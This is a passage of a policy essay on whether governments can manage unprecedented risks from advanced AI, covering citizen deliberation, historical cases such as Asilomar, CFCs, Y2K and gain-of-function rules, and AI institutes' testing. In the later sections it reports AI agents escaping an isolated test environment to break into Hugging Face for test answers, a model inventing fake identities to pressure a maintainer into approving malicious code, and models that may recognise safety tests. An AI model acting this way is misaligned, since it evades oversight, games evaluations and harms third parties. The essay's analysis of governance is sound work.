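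Anyone could take part, so the meetings attracted people who already cared about the subject. To hear from others, the organisers recruited 77 people for small groups that met twice. They started out less hostile and less certain than the people at the meetings. As they learned more, they grew more uneasy, although they also saw more possible benefits for medicine and poor countries. More information made people more favourable towards AI in the Stanford experiment and, on the whole, less favourable towards GM crops in these groups, so deliberation doesn't reliably move opinion in either direction.

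The debate was poorly timed, finishing before the results of the government's large field trials came out in October. In March 2004 ministers rejected GM beet and oilseed rape because the trials had found that growing them was worse for wildlife than growing ordinary varieties. They approved one type of GM maize, subject to conditions, but its developer, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks because it thought the conditions made the crop uneconomic. Most participants got the result they wanted, but ministers had relied mainly on the trials. Public hostility may have contributed to the strict conditions.

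In Denmark, citizens had a more direct route to parliament. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, which advised parliament, began holding consensus conferences, starting with one on genetic engineering in industry and agriculture. At each conference, about 15 lay citizens prepared over two weekends, questioned experts in public for several days and wrote their own report. After the 1987 conference, parliament left research on genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology programme. The citizens had influence, but that does not show whether they had judged the technology correctly.

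### Time, briefings and technical disputes

Deliberation is slow compared with a crisis. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* describes a panel that finished its third and last session in November 2026. According to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026), the process took three months and about 150 people took part in the final weekend. GM Nation took well over a year from the government's announcement to the organisers' report. Software may help more people deliberate at once, a possibility Fishkin explores in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, but people still need time to read and think.

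Public deliberation can help with a fast-moving danger if someone foresees the question in time. An assembly could not meet quickly enough to decide what to do about an AI model that was already copying itself onto rented computers, but it could decide beforehand whether officials may order a cloud company to shut down a customer's machines without first going to court. Such questions are harder to foresee when the risk is new, just as good questions for forecasters are harder to write.

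Choosing the experts is a more serious problem. Organisers can balance a briefing on the minimum wage because they know the main positions and who holds them. For a new danger, they have to decide which worries deserve a speaker before anyone knows which are sound. Giving two experts equal time might exaggerate the support for a fringe view, while dividing time according to each view's support might lead participants to overlook an early warning. Fiedler and colleagues' results also suggest that if the briefing repeats one side's points, readers will struggle to correct for the repetition even when they notice it.

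There is some evidence that participants respond to good arguments. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that the support people express during a discussion strongly predicts how the group's opinions will shift, especially when they justify their statements well. The prediction was not similarly stronger when their arguments were new. This suggests that deliberation does more than reward the loudest speaker, but also that groups may give no extra weight to unfamiliar facts, which are often what they most need to hear when facing a new danger.

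A well-justified argument can also be wrong. A layperson can notice that an expert has dodged a question, but may not know whether a model passed a safety test because it was safe or because it recognised the test. Superforecasters and specialists failed to settle their differences about AI in months of argument, so 150 citizens would be unlikely to settle them in three weekends. Researchers could test lay judgment more directly by giving panels technical disputes that have since been resolved, with the names removed, and counting how often the panels side with the experts who turned out to be right.

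### Values and legitimacy

Defenders of deliberation reply that settling technical disputes isn't its main purpose. Some choices about AI depend on what people value, and experts have no special authority over those. Suppose everyone agrees that delaying a new model by a year would reduce the chance of an accident that kills a million people from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but would also delay a medicine that would save 10,000 lives. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Someone still has to decide whether avoiding one enormous disaster matters more than saving the same expected number of people one at a time.

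Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes that a global citizens' assembly decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign backed by several research and civic groups, wants to build citizen deliberation into international AI governance.

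The reply is persuasive about values, but people cannot always separate values from facts. In the example above, everyone agreed on the probabilities. Suppose instead that one expert says the delay would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point and another says by an eighth of that. The delay would prevent as many deaths as it causes on the first estimate and far fewer on the second, so the assembly has to decide whom to believe.

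Public priorities may also differ from those of people who worry about unprecedented risks. In May 2026 California opened an online consultation about AI to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that drew the most support by October: holding companies responsible for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The first and last could cover catastrophes. Participants volunteered, so the results cannot show what a representative group of Californians would say, either before or after hearing from specialists.

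An assembly's legitimacy might also make voters more willing to accept expensive precautions against a danger that has never happened. That depends on whether people who didn't take part trust those who did, and on whether anyone has to act on the result. A global assembly would need governments or AI companies to enforce its decision even when a rival could gain by ignoring it.

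## Historical cases: how institutions met new dangers

Governments and companies have sometimes restrained a new technology before it did much harm, and experts have sometimes missed a disaster in their own field. These cases bear on all three of the sceptics' claims. It helps to ask in each case what was new, who held the specific knowledge, how much time there was, what general competence contributed and how it ended.

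### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut genes out of one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, a risk no one could estimate from past accidents, and Berg postponed the experiment.

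In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts that scientists complied voluntarily, although the technique had no practical use yet and had hurt nobody. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

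They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. The safest experiments needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets and filtered air. They also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and they postponed the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made rules of this kind a condition of its grants. Researchers then tested some of the fears, for example by exposing mice to bacteria that carried DNA from a tumour virus. The results were reassuring, and NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

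The scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference had almost all the specific knowledge about recombinant DNA. General competence mattered afterwards, because NIH's existing grants, committees and practice of revising its guidance allowed it to enforce the rules without a new law and loosen them as evidence came in. The biologists kept the research from outpacing their assessment of the risks by pausing it, which they could do because few laboratories had the technique and most of those relied on public money.

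This success is limited evidence for optimists, because the danger turned out to be small and a careless response might have ended just as well. Some critics quoted in The New Atlantis call the meeting alarmist, while others call it a way for experts to avoid outside regulation by writing their own rules. The participants left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was by then building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

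The rules lasted a long time. In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace them. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover all biological hazards and remove red tape for low-risk work.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The mechanism was new, and nobody had yet measured any damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

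In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. The Survey had been measuring ozone there from the ground since the 1950s. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its data-processing software flagged them as probable errors, and the scientists in charge had not finished checking them. The better-funded satellite programme was therefore slower to announce the ozone hole than a small team with an old instrument and a long record. Skill at handling routine data can delay an institution's response to unusual results.

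The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, committed rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, even though scientists had not yet settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and every member of the United Nations joined. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

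After chemists warned about CFCs, diplomats gave the Montreal Protocol much of its strength. They included a procedure that let a two-thirds majority tighten the cuts without asking every parliament to ratify a new agreement. They also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so no country could profit by taking over the business that others had given up. These are general diplomatic skills that also help with tariffs or fisheries. The diplomats could use them because thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the sceptics do not expect to have that much time with AI.

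The treaty was also a bargain for the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the skin cancers and other harms avoided would be worth more than a trillion dollars even if no other country acted. DuPont, the largest producer, fought regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible and its competitors would face the same rules.

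### The year-2000 computer fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program calculating the age of a pensioner born in 1930 would subtract 30 from 99 and get 69, but on 1 January 2000 it would subtract 30 from 0 and get −30. The fault was simple, but its scale was new because it affected payrolls, power stations and air traffic systems all over the world and would take effect everywhere at midnight.

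Programmers had warned about the Year 2000 bug since the 1970s, but most organisations ignored them until the mid-1990s. Governments and companies then handled it like any other large project. They listed their systems, ranked them, repaired them and tested the repairs. The American government appointed a coordinator in 1998, made agencies report their progress every quarter, and passed a law that protected companies from some lawsuits if they shared what they knew in good faith. The United States spent roughly $100 billion in all.

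The Year 2000 computer bug caused no widespread breakdown, though a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Critics of the spending on repairs point out that countries such as Italy spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that others had already repaired. Both are probably partly right, so it is hard to say how much of the spending prevented harm.

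Of the five cases, Y2K is the clearest success for general competence, because ordinary management handled most of the repairs once specialists had explained the fault. It is also the least like an unprecedented risk. The deadline was known to the second, and anyone who doubted the specialists could easily check their claims by setting a test computer's clock forward. Each organisation would also suffer from its own failures, so a bank did not need persuading to protect its own accounts.

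### The Federal Reserve before 2008

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is among the most competent public institutions. It employs hundreds of economists, and its leaders can act without Congress's approval. Its Federal Open Market Committee meets about eight times a year to set interest rates and publishes full transcripts five years later.

*Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2014) analysed transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings and found little recognition of a serious crisis as late as December 2007, four months after the market for mortgage-backed debt had seized up. The committee discussed falling house prices, bad mortgages and trouble in financial markets, but did not connect them. Lenders had made risky loans to home buyers, banks had packaged these loans into securities, and investors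 around the world had borrowed heavily to hold them, so losses on houses could bring down banks.

In *Seeing Like the Fed*, the sociologists Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017) blame the committee's main tool for understanding the economy, macroeconomic theory. As central banks then used it, the theory dealt with inflation, employment and growth, and barely covered how mortgages became securities. They connect this with research on how culture and thought affect what people notice. The committee's members did not lack information or ability, but they fitted new events into a framework built for other problems. This negative carry-over resembles the trouble that experienced emergency responders have when a crisis starts out looking like a normal incident.

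The Fed's publications show a similar gap. Of 14,253 documents from 1998 to 2008, only 12 mentioned Long-Term Capital Management, according to an article on VoxEU, an economics site. The near-collapse of that investment fund in 1998 had alarmed the Fed enough that it arranged a private rescue. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, raised some of the coming problems in a 2005 speech, but the concern did not last.

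Meeting transcripts are imperfect evidence of what Fed officials thought. Members knew the public would eventually read them, and a central banker who predicts a panic can help start one. The Fed's bank supervisors also worked mostly outside these meetings. Some members saw more than others. In December 2007 Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, told the committee that a credit crunch and a recession looked all too possible.

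Once the crisis was undeniable, the Fed quickly cut interest rates almost to zero and invented ways to lend to firms it had never lent to before. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, had spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression, so specific knowledge helped here too. American unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in 1933. The Fed was poor at noticing and judging the danger but good at deciding on a response and carrying it out, a combination that helps only when a danger leaves time to recover.

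### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new traits or strengthens the ones it has. Most of it is harmless, but in 2012 two teams supported by NIH published papers on how they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Defenders of the work said it would help scientists develop vaccines and decide which wild strains to watch. Critics said an accident with the altered virus could start a pandemic.

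The government's advisory board on biosecurity first recommended, unanimously, that the papers leave out the exact mutations, but later changed its mind. Wain-Hobson, a virologist and long-standing opponent of this research, recalls in *Caring, the problem within* that three senior NIH officials defended the work in the *Washington Post* ten days after the first decision, and that two of them were present when the board met again. Meanwhile, the researchers had voluntarily paused their work until early 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The government issued rules in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and suspended funding for some experiments for about three years.

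There were enough experts and committees, but many of the people who understood the experiments also did them, funded them or depended on the funders. The same had been true after the First World War, when the American Chemical Society successfully lobbied against a treaty banning chemical weapons. The New Atlantis concludes that the question was never a technical one that specialists could settle among themselves. This is a problem for sceptics who want governments to rely on people with specific knowledge, and also for optimists, since more capable staff inside NIH would not have made NIH more neutral.

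COVID-19 then killed millions of people, and some suspected that American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan was the cause. Most scientists still think the virus probably came from animals, though several American agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, without much confidence. In May 2024, more than four years after the outbreak began, the White House issued new rules that required special review for more studies. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

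### Soares's argument

In 2022 Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, cited this record as a reason to doubt that governments would act sensibly after an AI "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm them but small enough to survive. Many people who worry about AI expect such an accident and hope that governments will respond well to it. Soares said that the world had just had a warning shot about pandemics, and governments had not restricted even the research that might cause another pandemic.

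He argued that this should have been a much easier problem than AI. A small number of scientists wanted the research, the public paid for much of it, and the pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. With AI, enormous commercial interests favour going ahead, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. In early 2021 he had urged people who worried about AI to treat biological risk as a practice run, and by his account they tried hard and achieved almost nothing.

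Soares considered two reasons to stay hopeful. The first was that AI might need only small or crude interventions from governments, an idea he found hard to make sense of. The second was that sensible advisers might have been too junior in 2021 and might have more influence twenty years later. He had some sympathy with the second, but thought anyone relying on it should explain why governments would listen so much better in 2041.

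Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that a government is large and varied, so it can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. He added that COVID-19 is only one example and not overwhelming evidence. He thought this left some hope, perhaps 10 per cent, and that his reply would be much stronger if people could name harder problems than COVID-19 that governments had handled well. He suggested the year-2000 computer bug and the ban on biological weapons as candidates.

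Kokotajlo's reply leaves some hope for AI but gives up much of the case for general competence. If success at a hard task is only weak evidence of success at an easy one, then a reform that makes a government better at most things may not make it any better at handling AI. Another participant in the discussion said that governments do have a general factor of sanity, but that any one government's performance also varies tremendously from task to task. Psychologists found something similar when they looked for a general ability in small groups.

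Others challenged the evidence. One person who had worked on British pandemic policy had found it easy to influence. Another pointed out that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to pass a major law, so two years was too short a test. A warning shot could also change what AI companies do, even if governments don't change.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons as counterexamples

Nuclear non-proliferation is the strongest candidate for a success on a harder problem. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do. Nuclear weapons protect a country in a way nothing else does, so governments are far more tempted to build them than any virologist is to alter a flu virus. If governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons but not the alteration of flu viruses, Kokotajlo's point stands.

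The institutions that limited the spread of nuclear weapons had unusual help. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear powers, and each protected allies that it could threaten to abandon. American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Bombs also require enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, conspicuous plants that inspectors can look for. Nuclear weapons earn no money, whereas participants in the discussion noted that AI is profitable at every step until the dangerous one, and nobody knows where that step is. Even with these advantages, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed in India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

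Chemical weapons are a weaker counterexample. Governments agreed in 1925 not to use them in war and in 1993 not to possess them, and the United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. But gas had not broken the stalemate of the First World War, and armies with better weapons lost little by giving it up. Iraq used it in the 1980s and Syria in the 2010s, mostly on people who could not retaliate with it. Soares's critics thought banning the riskiest virus research should be about as hard as banning chemical weapons, which made the failure to do so by 2022 look worse.

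The ban on biological weapons, Kokotajlo's other suggestion, shows the risk of judging a treaty by who signed it. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### The American restrictions of 2025 and 2026

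During the 2022 discussion, someone asked whether Soares's estimate would change if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Governments did not do so in that time, but the United States has since restricted it.

The 2024 rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They missed the deadline, and Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a contractor for NIH, as saying he saw no practical reason for the delay.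 The policy came out on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. These outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct agent. Research that might meet this definition, but does not clearly do so, can go ahead after an independent body has reviewed it and advised the funding agency. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not covered. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for five years.

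This is a much stronger response than Soares saw in 2022, and it counts against the claim that governments will do nothing even after a catastrophe. It still falls well short of the coordination he had in mind.

The 2026 policy covers only work that the American government pays for. According to a footnote, stopping the rest would need new legislation. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research, along with a proposal to Congress for any powers they lacked, but the policy leaves the subject for a working group to explore. Wain-Hobson wrote that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not followed. The policy also exempts purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern.

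It is also unclear whether the restriction is sensible. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), officials had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease that few people had in mind when they worried about engineered pandemics. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until the agency issues its own instructions. The policy allows 120 days for these in one passage and 180 in another.

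How much this should change anyone's mind depends on why it happened. Suppose that before the pandemic someone gave a 30 per cent chance that the American government could respond well to a warning. She thought a restriction by late 2022 had a 60 per cent chance if the government was capable of this and a 20 per cent chance if it was not. Seeing no restriction, she should have lowered her estimate to about 18 per cent, which is a real change but far from proof. Suppose she then thought a restriction by 2026 had a 50 per cent chance under a capable government and a 30 per cent chance under an incapable one. If a restriction came, she should raise her estimate to about 26 per cent.

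The second step assumes that the restriction is evidence of the government's ability to learn. Wain-Hobson thinks that movement came from a very unexpected source, after thirteen years, following an election and a change of leadership at NIH. The New Atlantis describes opinion on the origin of COVID-19 as a badge of party loyalty. If a new president would have signed such an order whether or not the government worked well, the two probabilities are equal and her estimate should stay at 18 per cent. That reading seems closer to the truth, though elections are one way democracies correct officials who have stopped listening.

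The case counts against the sceptics' claim about speed. Officials took 441 days to complete a task that the president had given them 120 days to do, even though they had been writing rules on the subject since 2012.

### Whether incentives explain more than competence

In the discussion of Soares's argument, one participant remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding from past bans that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. The cases above can test this conclusion.

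| Case | Who wanted to carry on | What they were offered or faced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Most biologists in the field | A short pause, then work with precautions | Near-universal compliance in the open |
| CFCs | Manufacturers and their customers | Substitutes, and rivals under the same limits | Almost complete phase-out |
| Year-2000 fault | Nobody | Their own losses if they did nothing | Repairs finished on time |
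| Risky mortgage securities | Banks, investors, home buyers | Profits until the market turned | Crisis |
| Enhanced viruses | A few virologists and their funders | Repeated reviews, then a funding ban | American restriction after 13 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Many governments | Protection, pressure and inspection | Nine nuclear powers |
| Chemical weapons | Few armies | Little military loss | Broad ban, some violations |

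Sandberg's rule fits most of the cases in the table, but general competence does not explain why they turned out so differently. The American government was central to nearly all of them, and its overall quality varied too little to account for such different results. If anything, the agency with the strongest reputation, the Federal Reserve, had the worst failure to notice a danger. Competence might still explain why countries facing the same danger fared differently, a question that studies of the pandemic tried to answer.

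Two cases fit this pattern badly, though. Hardly anyone wanted enhanced viruses, yet restricting them still took thirteen years. The few who did want them cared a great deal and advised the agency that funded the research, while the many who might have died in an accident did not know the research existed. The number of people who want something therefore matters less than how much influence they have over the decision. In the second case, banks had every reason to keep selling mortgage securities, but the members of the Federal Reserve's committee gained nothing from missing a crash. They missed it because of how they understood the economy, which is a matter of knowledge and judgment.

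The rule can also become circular. CFCs look easy to give up now because the world gave them up. In 1980 manufacturers described them as essential, and a researcher who asked industry about demand would have classed them as hard to give up. A proper test would measure demand before the outcome was known, for example from sales and the price of the nearest substitute.

Capable people can also change incentives. The diplomats at Montreal removed the advantage of staying outside the treaty, and Congress made it safer for companies to share what they knew about the year-2000 fault. An optimist can say that changing incentives is what general competence is for. These changes worked where a tolerable substitute existed or where each party was protecting itself. Nobody has found a substitute for advanced AI that its developers would accept. Wain-Hobson, who spent years trying to restrict a kind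 of research with almost no commercial value, expects little control over AI because so much money depends on it.

### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

If the first three cases count as successes and the other two as failures, the success rate is three in five. Even for a random sample, that would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, and these cases are not a random sample. People remember Asilomar and Montreal because they make good stories, and writers choose cases to suit whether they want to encourage or discourage. All five cases are also mostly American, so they provide little evidence about how a weaker state would have done.

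Hindsight makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. The Federal Reserve's critics now know which of the many worrying signs in 2007 mattered. A committee that had taken every such sign seriously for twenty years would have raised many false alarms, and nobody has counted those. The sample of historical cases also can't include a danger that destroyed the society facing it, because no one would be left to write the history.

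Near-misses are the largest gap in the historical record. An inspector who prevents an accident leaves little or no record of it, and a laboratory that has an accident may prefer not to report it. In 1977, an influenza virus almost identical to strains from about 1950 spread around the world. It had changed so little that it seemed to have been kept frozen in between. Many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. No public record establishes the cause or shows whether anyone involved changed how they worked.

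## How governments have handled advanced AI since 2023

Governments' handling of AI itself is the only evidence that doesn't rely on analogy. It bears on all three of the sceptics' claims, but it is still incomplete. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, the public bodies that specialise in advanced AI are about three years old, and much of their work is confidential. The record so far can show how quickly governments noticed changes, hired people and used their powers, but not whether any of that would be enough in the worst case.

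### Three specialist bodies

Britain moved first, announcing a £100 million taskforce in April 2023 to work on the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. By November ministers had turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which they renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. It advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, well above ordinary civil service pay. Ministers gave it no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release, so it depends on companies' agreement.

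The United States announced its own institute in the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Companies share models with it voluntarily. In 2025 it published a useful comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but by August 2026 Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

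Management of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has been chaotic. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff already report informally to the White House. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. In June, a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a firm legal basis and authorise its funding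 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Office, which the European Commission created in early 2024, has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers, test their models and propose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It had more than 125 staff by 2025, though many work on promoting AI or on other parts of the law, and it recruited technical specialists on the Commission's standard pay scales. It also buys or borrows outside expertise. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, gives it technical assistance and also partners with the British institute.

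| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Resources | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | More than 125 staff in 2025 |
| Technical pay | Up to about £145,000 | Federal pay scales | Commission pay scales |
| Powers over companies | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand documents, test and fine |
| Access to models | By agreement, sometimes before release | By agreement | By legal demand since August 2026 |
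| Main public output | Regular test results | Reports, until they stopped in 2026 | Guidelines and a code of practice |

The British institute is the best example so far of a generally capable state quickly acquiring specialist understanding of a new danger. The Treasury found the money, ministers relaxed the usual limits on pay, and existing security agencies helped. This general competence produced a specific capability within months. The American government can also draw on money, universities and security agencies, and it has most of the world's leading AI companies on its territory, yet its centre is still small and leaderless. An optimist about general competence can fairly call it bad management to lose two directors in four months, but nobody could have predicted the difference between the two bodies from the countries' overall scores for government effectiveness. Political priorities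 seem to explain more of the difference than general competence does.

### Eight months of hacking tests

The AI Security Institute's work on hacking is a good test of speed because the institute has measured the same kind of ability repeatedly. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and records whether a model can take one over without human help. In April 2026 it announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a small, weakly defended network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The model completed all of them in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

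OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched that result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's explanation that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a developer can produce a model that is good at hacking without intending to.

The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public authority on computer security, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models beat the range in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.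 Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newest model typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The public would not get the same results from the released version. But the safeguards are the developer's own, and someone who stole the model could try to remove them.

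Even specialists have trouble keeping up with this pace. The institute tracks the longest tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measuring length by how long a task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models improved faster than that. At the February rate, this length roughly doubles during the five months it takes to build a new range, so if designers aim for a test twice as hard as current models can manage, models will have caught up by the time it is finished.

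The sceptics' claim about speed needs refining here, because the government noticed quickly. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI released the model a few days later, and the results were public by the start of December. The response was slower and weaker. The NCSC could immediately tell organisations to reassess their resilience, but every company and hospital then had to find the time and money to do so. The institute could not have stopped the release, whatever it found. OpenAI had itself rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level on its scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended real systems by itself, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

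Testing can also create risks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of a separate test by the institute, in which an Anthropic model invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of harm. A less expert body might not have known what to look for, but the incident would not have happened without the test.

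### Five years of one law

The EU's AI Act took more than five years to go from a first draft to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. The Commission published that draft in April 2021, with no rules for such models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to add them before reaching a deal in December 2023. The act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

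A different part of the act covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications. These rules were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 11-fold during a 16-month delay. At the older estimate of eight months per doubling, it would grow fourfold. The institute changed its estimate within three months, and nobody knows whether either trend will last.

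The delay affects ordinary uses of AI more than the most capable models, and the rules for those models took effect on time. Legislators wrote these rules in general terms, requiring developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice that accompanies the act counts hacking among these risks, so nobody had to amend the law when models learned to break into networks. This supports the optimists' view, since drafting a law that still makes sense after the technology has changed is a general skill. However, by December 2026 the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well it uses them.

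The institute can publish a test result in weeks because the result binds nobody, so it can't replace the act, which is legally binding. The EU needed years partly because 27 governments, a parliament and the affected companies all had a say in rules that carry large fines. A government could shorten the process by giving an agency broad powers in advance, as Winter and Bullock propose, but the results would then depend heavily on how well that agency judges technical evidence.

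### Who could act after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test environment that was meant to be isolated. They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models, and accessed five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. No one was hurt, so this was the sort of small accident that might prompt governments to act.

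| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the break-in | 0 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a report on it | 36 |
| September | California announces an investigation, and President Trump asks AI companies to police themselves | About 40 to 70 |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 71 |
| 4 October | News of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" | 75 |
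| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

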